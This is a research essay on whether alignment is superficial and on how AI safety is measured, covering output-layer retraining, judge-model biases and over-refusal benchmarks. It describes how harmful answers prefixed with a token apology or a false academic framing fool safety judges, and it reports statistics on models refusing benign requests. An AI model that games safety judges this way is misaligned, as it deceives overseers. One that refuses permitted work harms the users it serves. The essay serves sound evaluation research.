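"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a small number of examples is enough to make a good assistant. It fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, mostly popular answers from internet forums and how-to articles. Raters found the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The model did less well on safety. Only 13 of the examples showed the assistant refusing all or part of a request, and the model responded safely to six of ten malicious requests.

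Lin and colleagues looked for more direct evidence by comparing base and tuned models word by word. A tuned model answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same text so far and checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. That token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The biggest differences were mostly in words related to style or safety, such as "However", "Thank", "sorry" and "cannot", and the two models differed less as an answer went on.

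These percentages are weaker evidence than they look. In an answer of 100 tokens, the base model would rank a different token first at about 22 positions, and a single token can decide whether a sum is right or a reply is a refusal. The base model was also continuing the tuned model's text, which probably kept its predictions closer to the tuned model's.

The pattern is weaker for reasoning models. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters to a small base model in the same way in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* Most of the differences were again in stylistic words, such as "wait" and "perhaps", but they didn't fade. The rate of disagreement fell to about 20% of positions early in the answer, then rose to about 30% and stayed there. A small reasoning model agreed closely with the large one throughout, so the difference in size is unlikely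 to be the cause.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, tested the idea on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, on progressively larger sets of maths problems. Formatting mistakes had mostly gone after 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with more examples.

They also compared training on 1,000 maths problems with training on LIMA's 1,000 general examples. The maths-trained model solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA-trained model 14.7%, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84.4% of the time. So surface style can raise a judge's helpfulness score too, even when most of the answers are wrong. On questions that required combining several facts, however, GPT-4o favoured the more accurate model.

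### Copying the tuned model with one layer

At each position in a text, a language model ends its computation with a list of numbers, h, which represents the text so far. The output layer is a matrix W with one row per token in the vocabulary. Multiplying W by h gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Chen and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They froze the rest of the base model, so that h was always what the base model would have computed anyway.
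2. They added a correction, ΔW, to the output matrix. Training could change nothing else.
3. They gave the same text to this model and to the fully tuned one and compared their probabilities for the next token.
4. They adjusted ΔW to make the total difference over all positions as small as possible.

The quantity they minimised is

L(ΔW) = Σₜ KL( tuned model's probabilities at t ‖ softmax((W + ΔW)·hₜ) )

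KL, the measure of difference also used in context distillation, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The researchers used the tuned model as a teacher because new training examples might have taught the layer something that assistant training had not.

Only the frozen layers relate words to one another, so Chen and colleagues call whatever the new output layer can learn "superficial knowledge". The method takes a lot of compute in practice, since it needs a fully tuned model to copy, but it can be used to measure how much of the tuning a new output layer can reproduce.

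### Results for Llama-2

About 3,100 training questions came from the same four collections as the test questions: school maths problems, prompts that may draw out toxic language, harmful requests and factual questions. GPT rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and the third column below gives the share rated 5. The toxicity score comes from an automatic classifier.

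| Llama-2 model | Maths correct | Harmful answers | Toxicity score | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 3.7% | 66% | 0.77 | 34% |
| 7B with URIAL | 4.9% | 7% | 0.00 | 41% |
| 7B, fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8% | 84% | 0.86 | 42% |
| 7B with new output layer | 14.0% | 0% | 0.00 | 66% |
| 7B, fully tuned | 23.0% | 0% | 0.00 | 68% |
| 13B, base | 6.6% | 80% | 0.85 | 23% |
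| 13B with URIAL | 17.7% | 5% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 13B, fine-tuned on LIMA's examples | 11.4% | 82% | 0.91 | 51% |
| 13B with new output layer | 22.6% | 0% | 0.00 | 55% |
| 13B, fully tuned | 32.4% | 0% | 0.00 | 71% |

As shares of the tuned gain, the results for URIAL and the new output layer are:

| | Harmful requests | Maths | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL, 7B | 89% | 6% | 21% |
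| New output layer, 7B | 100% | 53% | 94% |
| URIAL, 13B | 94% | 43% | 56% |
| New output layer, 13B | 100% | 62% | 67% |

On harmful requests, URIAL came close to full tuning at both model sizes. On maths, it gave the 7B model almost none of the gain from full tuning, although GPT-4 had rated that model's answers with URIAL as more helpful than the tuned model's. The new output layer did better than URIAL on everything that left room for improvement, but it also came closer to full tuning on safety than on maths.

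Measuring recovery as a share of full tuning's gain makes the maths results look better than they are. Full tuning closed only 20% of the gap to a perfect maths score for the 7B model and 28% for the 13B model, so recovering half of that gain still left most problems unsolved. On harmful requests, full tuning closed the whole gap.

Truthfulness, like refusal, can evidently depend largely on the output layer, at least in the smaller model, which doesn't fit a simple division between shallow safety and deep ability. With the new layer, the 7B model's truthfulness score came within two points of the tuned model's, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 100 test questions. The 13B model recovered only two-thirds of the gain from tuning.

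Training on LIMA's examples made the 7B model more willing to answer harmful requests, raising its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 84%. The 13B model's rate rose by two points, which could easily be chance. A small fine-tune therefore doesn't make a model safer by itself. LIMA's examples mostly show an assistant answering what people ask, so they probably had the same effect as the ordinary instructions that Bianchi and colleagues used.

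The same examples lowered the rate of harmful answers in two other base models, from 92% to 68% in Mistral-7B and from 29% to 17% in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. But Mistral's maths accuracy fell from 22.4% to 1.4%, so it may simply have become worse at answering anything. The new output layer again did much more for safety than for maths. On harmful requests, it recovered 93% of Mistral's gain from tuning and 100% of Qwen's. In maths, it recovered 25% of Mistral's gain and 38% of Qwen's.

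### The pastry bill

One of the maths problems shows what the new layer changed. A customer buys 3 dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 a dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base Llama-2 model ignored the quantities and added the three prices, which gave $203. The tuned model multiplied each price by its quantity, then added $204, $160 and $330 to get the correct answer, $694.

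With the new output layer, the base model began "To find the total cost", as the tuned model had. It multiplied each price by the right quantity, wrote down the same three amounts, and added them up to $894. For the first digit of that total, the tuned model's first choice was 6 and the base model's was 8, and the new layer hadn't changed the base model's choice.

Most of the new layer's substitutions in this answer look stylistic, such as "To" for the start of a heading and "find" for "solve". But they led the model to set out the problem item by item, and it then did three multiplications it had previously skipped. A change of style can therefore bring out real ability, so it is hard to say how much of the gain in maths was only stylistic.

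The wrong sum suggests a limit to what retraining the output layer can do. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to a lack of deeper ability to reason and combine information. In another of their examples, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The new layer again produced a tidy explanation, but the model left out one of the threes and answered 180 metres instead of 540.

### Blunt requests and a large layer

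The safety result is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. The harmful requests were blunt questions from AdvBench, a standard collection, and the researchers had trained the new layer on 421 others from the same collection. Zero harmful answers to 100 requests is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. The tuned model scored zero as well, so the test couldn't distinguish the two models, which might still differ on disguised requests.

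The strict definition of harm matters less because the average mark with the new layer was 1.00, the lowest possible. Otherwise, counting only the highest mark as harmful could have hidden many partly harmful answers. Chen and colleagues also didn't test safe requests that resemble harmful ones, which is a bigger gap. The maths scores show only that the model hadn't started refusing everything.

It is also unclear in what sense the new layer is small. *Llama 2* describes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023) gives the length of h as 4,096 for the 7B model and 5,120 for the 13B one. Multiplying the vocabulary size by the length of h gives about 131 million trainable weights for the smaller model and 164 million for the larger. That is under 2% of each model, but 32,000 times as many numbers as a steering vector for one layer of the same model. The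 output layer is shallow because it comes at the end and can't change how the model combines earlier words.

The output layer can still use information that the rest of the model has computed. If h already differs between harmful and harmless requests, one matrix is enough to turn that difference into a refusal. The result fits the explanation that the model already had the ability, though the experiment doesn't test this directly. Researchers have traced refusal to small parts of particular models, but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, cautions that these findings don't show that safety as a whole is a filter attached to the end of the model.

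A second version of the correction worked on other models. It adjusts the base model's highest token scores instead of using h, so it can move between models with the same vocabulary. Chen and colleagues trained it on the 7B model and attached it to the 13B base model, where harmful answers fell from 80% to zero and maths improved by 40% of the gain from tuning. They also tried it on a copy of Llama-2-chat that had lost its safety through further fine-tuning. The correction cut harmful answers from 96% to 8%, while URIAL's prompt cut them only to 93%. Much of what makes these models refuse blunt requests must therefore be fairly general, though the correction itself could be large, since a full matrix connecting 32,000 scores to 32,000 corrections has about a billion entries.

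The maths result depends heavily on the starting point. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gave the same base models a few worked examples before each problem, and the models scored 14.6% (7B) and 28.7% (13B), averaged over this test and a harder one. The new output layer reached only 14.0% and 22.6% on this test alone, so worked examples seem to draw out at least as much ability. The base models' scores of 3.7% and 6.6% evidently understated what they could do. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that, before training, a model with a hidden ability can look the same as a model that lacks it.

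### How short a program can be

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on which layer changes. They define the complexity of a task T as the length of the shortest program P that reaches a chosen score δ on it. If the program can use a model with weights θ, the complexity is

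C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, θ) ≥ δ }

On this definition, the hypothesis is that many tasks that would take a very long program on their own need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

A test made up only of harmful requests isn't a complex task in this sense, because a program can pass it without a model by refusing every request. A refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" takes about 300 bits. No single fixed reply would score well on a test of school maths. Vergara-Browne and colleagues didn't measure harmlessness, but their definition makes precise the idea that refusing is easy.

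No general method can compute the shortest length, so the researchers built short programs and counted their bits. Some programs contained a prompt with examples, some a compressed set of training examples, and others a small set of added weights. The count includes the Python script but not the model or standard software libraries. Each program's length is only an upper limit, since a shorter program may exist.

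The three base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on the same maths test that Chen and colleagues used. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Another program of about half a kilobyte raised Olmo3-7B's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Instruction-following scores reached their maximum only with programs of a little over a megabyte. By comparison, the 131 million weights of Llama-2-7b's output layer take up 262 megabytes at 16 bits each.

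These results suggest that small changes to a model can also produce useful abilities. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues retrained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B for maths, they got a long program with low accuracy, and other methods did better with far fewer bits. The low maths scores in Chen and colleagues' output-layer experiment may therefore reflect the limits of changing only that layer more than how much a base model has to learn.

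The hypothesis doesn't explain everything that full tuning adds. The small model SmolLM3's best score on the maths test was 58.4% with its base version and 82.8% with its fully tuned version. The base version of Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, whereas the fully tuned version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. The tuning data included training problems from the same maths collection, which may explain part of the difference.

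Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made an even smaller change. They trained only thirteen numbers. Random matrices, which were not trained, spread these numbers across the layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score on the maths test rose from 76% to 91%. In a second experiment, training thirteen numbers raised the average over six maths tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion weights. But this model had already been through assistant training, and the researchers note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their initial training.

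The training method also mattered. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct final answers, training thirteen numbers was enough to reach 91%. Training the same thirteen to imitate written solutions reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation wastes capacity on irrelevant details of the text, while a reward for correctness carries little information, all of it relevant.

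A short program can still take a lot of work to find, and its length doesn't measure that work. To reach 91%, the model went through 7,500 problems three times, with four attempts at each problem and an answer key to mark them. By contrast, URIAL's instruction not to give harmful answers took a few sentences to write.

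## Adding an apology to a harmful answer

Most of the harmlessness gains so far are based on scores from judge models. Refusals often open with an apology, so a judge may treat the apology itself as a sign of safety. If it did, a model that apologised and then gave the harmful answer anyway would score better on harmlessness without being any safer.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by adding an apology to answers that models had already written. They used 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxic language, sexual content and child sexual abuse, with 2,303 pairs of answers. Two specialists labelled the safer answer in each of the 1,152 pairs about child sexual abuse, and three trained annotators labelled the rest. The added sentence was "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this." Everything after it stayed the same, so one answer began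 with the apology and then listed the ten requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real.

The researchers ran two tests on eleven judge models. In the tie test, each judge compared an answer with a copy that began with the apology. The two were equally safe, so the judge should have called a tie. In the win-rate test, each judge compared answers from two models, before and after the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers. A judge that ignored apologies would have given that model the same share of wins both times.

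| Judge | Tie test: net preference for the apology | Win-rate test: change in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 |
| Command R | −49 | −8 |

The win-rate figures are closer to real use, because people normally use judges to compare answers that differ in content. They are also much smaller. When two answers are identical apart from an apology, even a slight preference for apologies can decide every case. If the answers differ in substance, that preference matters only when the judge finds them about equally safe. GPT-4 Turbo's 97 therefore shows that it preferred apologies consistently, but the preference may have been slight.

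A 15-point shift could still reverse the ranking of two similar models. But the win-rate test is also artificial, because the researchers added the apology to every answer, while models mostly apologise when they are refusing.

### Order, length and cited sources

The order of the answers often mattered more than the apology. In the win-rate test, Claude 3 Haiku favoured whichever answer came second by 29 points and GPT-4o mini by 23. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, which removes this bias from the apology figures, but it would still affect a study that showed each pair only once.

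When the researchers had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. In the tie test, several judges preferred the shorter version. The judges' instructions included an example in which a longer rewording counted as a tie, which may have helped them disregard length, but included no such example for apologies. Adding a made-up source lowered win rates by up to eight points, and no judge clearly favoured answers with one.

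Panels of judges reduced these effects but didn't remove them. The best panel took a majority vote of Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. The researchers chose Sonnet and Llama partly because the two models favoured answers in opposite positions, so their errors would tend to cancel. Apologies and answer order still affected the panel's verdicts, which agreed with the human labels 70% of the time, about as often as those of the best single judges.

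Judges that agreed more often with human labels were not necessarily better at ignoring apologies. Command R Plus was least swayed by apologies but agreed with the labels only 62% of the time, which tied for the lowest rate. If most of the safe answers in a labelled set begin with an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by treating an apology as a sign of safety.

### Newer judge models

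Those eleven judges date from 2023 and 2024. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, tested a mostly newer set. Their judges marked single answers as safe or unsafe, as most harmlessness tests do. The team put fixed text before or after 300 harmful answers, which otherwise stayed the same. One text declined the request "as stated" and then offered to speak hypothetically. Another claimed that the material was for a university course. The table gives the share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe":

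| Judge | After the token refusal | After the claim about a course |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, told to ignore tone and framing | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 0.3% |

GPT-4o mini did badly in both studies. Its first instructions already included a warning that an answer is unsafe if it refuses and then gives the details. Shorter instructions to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content removed most of the problem, so the weakness depends on the instructions as well as the model. DeepSeek-Chat's result may be chance, because its verdicts were inconsistent on 4.8% of answers when it graded the same text three times.

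Disclaimers, hedges and moralising had much less effect when they came without a refusal or a false context. They changed about 2% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% for the other judge models. They sometimes made a judge stricter. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful answers it had missed before a disclaimer was added to the front of them.

The two largest effects also varied by subject. The token refusal changed 46% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on disinformation but none of its 17 verdicts on malware. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a framing sentence blends into prose more easily than into code. They didn't test the strongest models as judges, and the answers came from GPT-4 and older models.

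Other checks on judges gave mixed results. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 94.8% of 97 answers, and all five of its errors were safe answers that it called harmful. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found judges more reliable on overt harm such as violence than on bad financial advice. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three fairly small judge models labeled about 280,000 answers from fifteen benchmarks, and all three agreed on only about 22% of them.

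### Scoring by keyword

Keyword scoring is much easier to fool, and researchers still used it in 2026. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) scored about 215,000 answers mainly by checking for any of 30 refusal phrases, with a judge model as a second measure. An answer with one of the phrases counted as a refusal whatever else it contained, so a harmful answer that opened with an apology on the list would always pass.

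Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot (2026), in *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, found another problem when they audited their earlier work on eight models that read both images and text. Some of their safety prompts told the model to consider whether a request was "harmful, illegal, or unethical". The models often repeated these words before answering normally, and the keyword rule treated "harmful" and "unethical" as signs of refusal. The rule flagged 7,532 of 28,000 answers to harmless requests as refusals, while a judge model's labels implied only about 138.

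About 90% of the flagged answers that the judge considered ordinary came from versions with this kind of prompt. The error therefore doesn't cancel out in comparisons of a model with and without the prompt. On harmful requests, a combination of two safety prompts raised the keyword safety score in 27 of 32 comparisons, but the researchers can't tell how much of the rise was real because they didn't keep the full set of answers and so couldn't mark them again.

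Keyword lists can also miss real refusals. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a standard list found 53 of the 94 refusals that two annotators had identified, mainly because models declined in less direct language. A judge model trained for the task found 87 of them.

The choice of scorer can even reverse a result. In *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested SafeInfer, a method that amplifies activations associated with safety, on a 7B reasoning model. On one set of harmful requests, the keyword refusal rate fell from 52% to 24%, but the share of answers that the judge model Llama Guard 3 rated safe rose from 53% to 66%.

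Lists of harmful words have the opposite fault. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) gives the example of a refusal that calls a request "harmful and illegal" and gets a harm score of 30, while a dangerous answer that avoids the listed words gets zero. However, phrase matching may count refusals of harmless requests more accurately than a harm classifier does. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 usually undercounted these refusals in fine-tuned models.

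### Judges that count every answer as harmful

A judge model can also make mistakes unrelated to apologies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that gave a yes-or-no verdict on whether an attack had succeeded. When the researchers checked it on harmless requests, which contained no attack, it still reported success for 61% to 70% of the answers from four models. On harmful requests, the success rate it reported was within a percentage point of one minus the refusal rate. The judge was detecting whether the model had answered rather than whether the answer was harmful, and the researchers discarded its results.

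This error overstates harm, and it can also overstate the gain from a light-touch method. Suppose a base model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests, but only 50 of those answers would help anyone do harm. If a method makes the model refuse everything, its harmlessness score rises by 80 points when the judge counts every answer as harmful, but by 50 when the judge counts only the useful ones. Base models often give useless answers, so part of their low starting score may come from judges that count every answer as harmful.

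Even an accurate judge's risk ratings don't distinguish good behaviour from inability. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested models that handle both text and images, using a panel of three judges whose average scores correlated at 0.962 with people's. A refusal scored 0 for risk and a harmless answer scored 1. On its image-to-text task, the model Show-o gave no harmful answers and averaged 1.00, so it refused virtually no requests. It may have been unable to do what they asked.

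### The audit of HELM Safety

Harmlessness scores depend on the choice of requests as well as the judge. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited HELM Safety, Stanford University's public comparison of models. Four of its datasets test whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items. These three datasets are saturated, meaning they can hardly distinguish one model from another. A light-touch method could add at most six to eight points to an average model's score on them.

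The fourth dataset, HarmBench, had an average pass rate of 67%. It contains blunt harmful requests, harmful requests set in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If a single tendency to refuse harm explained all the results, one ability score per model should predict which items that model passes. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. Using a separate score for each of the three kinds of request gave clearly better predictions than the best single-score method.

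Models' copyright scores had correlations of only 0.45 and 0.60 with their scores for blunt requests and for scenarios, which had a correlation of 0.79 with each other. Whether a model reproduces a protected text probably depends mostly on whether it memorised the text. A model that has memorised less could therefore get a better HarmBench score without being any more likely to refuse a dangerous request. These results depend on HELM's scoring, in which two judge models marked each answer. The audit counted an item as passed only if both gave full marks.

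### Length and format in helpfulness ratings

Style also affects judgments of helpfulness. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown, which adds headings, bold text and lists. The format score below is the share of cases in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose plain prose. The length score is the same calculation for answers padded to nearly three times their original length.

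| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The markdown might have been easier to read, so two people compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. But the judges also responded to substance. When one answer had been cut short, they chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

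The objection to the tie test for apologies also applies to these preferences, since format matters less when the answers differ in content. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) did examine ordinary answers, and found an average correlation of 0.999 between four older judges' marks for style and their overall marks. Style may have determined the overall mark, or the judges may have given every quality of an answer much the same mark.

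People respond to style as well. On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, separated the effect of style from the rest. The usual ranking gives each model a strength β chosen to fit the votes. They added a term for style:

log-odds that A beats B = (β_A − β_B) + γ·z

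Here z is the difference in style between the two answers and γ is how much voters reward it. For length, z is the difference in tokens divided by the total, so answers of 520 and 500 tokens give about 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. The team did the same for headings, bold text and lists. Length had by far the largest effect.

With style held constant, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved into a tie for first place. The adjustment may remove too much, because what makes an answer longer, such as explaining its reasoning, sometimes also makes it better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a later ranking that controls for length, markdown and loading time.

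### How much of the gap judge bias can explain

When researchers score harmlessness by keyword, bias in the scoring could in principle account for the entire gain, because a model can produce the listed phrases without refusing anything. Gains measured only this way, including some from steering, need to be checked by people or a good judge model.

Bias can explain less of the gain when a model judges the answers. When GPT marked the answers of the 7B Llama-2 base model, URIAL's prompt cut the share that got the worst possible mark for harm from 66% to 7%. If the prompt had only added a token refusal to each of those answers, and the judge was as prone to this bias as GPT-4o mini, about a fifth of the harmful answers would have passed. The share would then have fallen to about 53%, which is 13 points of the 59-point drop. This estimate is rough because the judge and its scale were different,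 but the bias would have to be several times stronger to explain the result.

Judge bias also can't explain gains that people confirmed by reading the answers, as they did for RAIN. If a model apologises and then actually refuses, its harmlessness score is right despite the bias, but the score doesn't measure whether the model would also refuse harmless requests.

The bias probably raises helpfulness scores too, which hides part of the gap. URIAL's friendly openings and numbered lists may help explain why GPT-4 rated the 7B model's answers so highly, although the answers did no better when a program checked whether they followed instructions. Correcting only the harmlessness scores would narrow the gap, but correcting the helpfulness scores too could widen it again.

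## Matched harmful and harmless requests

A harmlessness score can be misleading if the test contains only harmful requests, even when the judge model recognises every refusal correctly. To check whether a model refuses selectively, researchers pair harmful requests with harmless ones that look like them and count how many of each the model refuses.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the safe requests that many of the experiments above used to measure over-refusal. It contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program) or where to buy a can of coke. It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as replacing the Python process with a person. A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will treat both versions of that question alike.

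Röttger and colleagues read the answers themselves. Llama-2-chat 70B, with Meta's original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%. Mistral's 7B model fully refused under 1% of the safe questions, but it also answered very dangerous ones. A safety prompt made it safer and raised its full refusals of safe questions to 9.6%. The researchers concluded that the models were too sensitive to particular words.

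These questions soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-3-70B answered nearly all of the safe ones properly, and offers a replacement with 80,000 safe requests. To create them, a model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful requests and reworded each into several safe ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. The benchmark also has a hard set of about 1,000 safe requests that several leading models had refused, and a set of 600 harmful requests.

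Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing the harmful requests and refusing the hard safe ones was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Most of the models that looked safest were those that refused the most overall. The true correlation may be somewhat weaker, because some requests labeled safe may be harmful. In a check against experts, the voting models passed about 16% of harmful requests as safe. Any such requests would tend to end up in the hard set, because models refuse them, and a cautious model would then lose marks for refusing correctly.

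### Youden's J

A single number can combine the two refusal rates. Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, is

J = (refusal rate on requests the model should refuse) − (refusal rate on requests it should answer)

| Model's behaviour | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Refuses nearly everything | 95% | 90% | 0.05 |
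| Refuses selectively | 70% | 5% | 0.65 |
| Refuses nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 |

J ranks the selective model first by a wide margin, while an ordinary harmlessness score would rank it third. The program that refuses every request scores zero on J. The steering that made Qwen3-4B refuse more requests on XSTest, both harmful and harmless, lowered its J from 0.65 to 0.43.

J is easier to understand than d′, but it depends on how readily a model refuses as well as on its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the earlier example based on Gupta and Tanwisuth's averages, lowering the refusal threshold raises J from 0.69 to 0.74 with no change in d′. Lowering it much further, to −1, reduces J to 0.56, because the model then refuses 43% of the harmless requests. Refusing more often can therefore raise J slightly, but it can't raise J much unless the model already separates the two kinds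 of request fairly well.

### RefusalBench

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) used J to compare 19 models on biology research requests in May 2026. It has 141 requests in 47 groups of three. The requests in a group ask for the same kind of task, but one concerns a benign target, one a borderline target and one a dual-use target, where the work could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Each model answered every request five times. Judge models sorted the answers, and they came from companies with no model in the main comparison.

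Overall refusal rates ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. The last column below replaces the dual-use requests with a separate set of 15 openly harmful ones:

| Model | All requests refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J | J with openly harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
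| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Grok 4.20 had the best J, 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused the most requests, and it refused benign ones almost as often as dual-use ones. Both Claude models would get a perfect harmlessness score on the dual-use requests, yet the newer one refused more than twice as many benign requests as the older one.

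How well a model did also depends on which requests it should have refused. Gemini 3.1 Pro did excellently if it only needed to refuse the openly harmful requests, but poorly if it should have refused the dual-use ones too. Weidener and colleagues assigned risk levels mainly by the organism a target came from, using official lists, and didn't assess how dangerous an answer would be. Their dual-use requests kept a legitimate research purpose, so answering some of them may have been right.

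Counting refusals also misses partial help. Nine of the 18 frontier models (the leading models, here excluding Llama 3.3) refused fewer than half of the dual-use requests but answered at least a tenth of them with hedges or omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 64% of them. Nobody checked whether these answers left out the dangerous parts or included them with a warning, so they may only sound careful.

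Weidener and colleagues work for Applied Scientific Intelligence, a company that serves researchers and so has an interest in models that refuse less. They published the code and the main set of requests, so others can check the counts. Nearly all of the Claude models' refusals carried the same reason code, and the researchers think a filter outside the model may have produced many of them. In that case, J would describe the service a customer gets more than the model's own judgement.

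### A second biology test

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, sorts requests by the information they ask for. Fifteen specialists wrote 398 requests that models should refuse for ordinary users and 144 that they should answer. The benign set deliberately includes questions close to the boundary. The team ran each of 52 models ten times on each request.

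Most models answered over 98% of the benign requests, and only a few over-refused heavily. Claude Opus 4.7 was one of them, refusing 95.5% of the risky requests but answering only 78.7% of the benign ones. Its J was still 0.74, far above its 0.23 in RefusalBench. Grok 4.20 also lost its clear RefusalBench lead over Claude Opus 4.6, scoring about 0.77 against at least 0.80. Both benchmarks show that a high refusal rate can hide over-refusal, but their results differ too much for either to establish which model has the best judgement.

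Marshall and colleagues also found a large gain in harmlessness with very little loss of helpfulness. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky requests rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the rate at which it answered benign ones changed by no more than about two points. Its J therefore rose by roughly 0.3, far more than the threshold example above could explain. Nearly all of its refusals in July came from the programming interface, compared with none in May, so Google had probably added or changed a filter around the model. The improvement is real for users, but it isn't evidence that a prompt or a small fine-tune would do the same, and the cost of building the filter is unknown.

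### Few harmful answers without many refusals

J assumes that a harmless response to a harmful request is a refusal. In October 2026, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, measured harmful answers and refusals separately. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to several GPT models, both alone and inside science agents, which are programs that connect a model to research tools and let it work in several steps. These are the averages over three runs of the requests as written, with no attempt at trickery:

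| System | Harmful answers | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|
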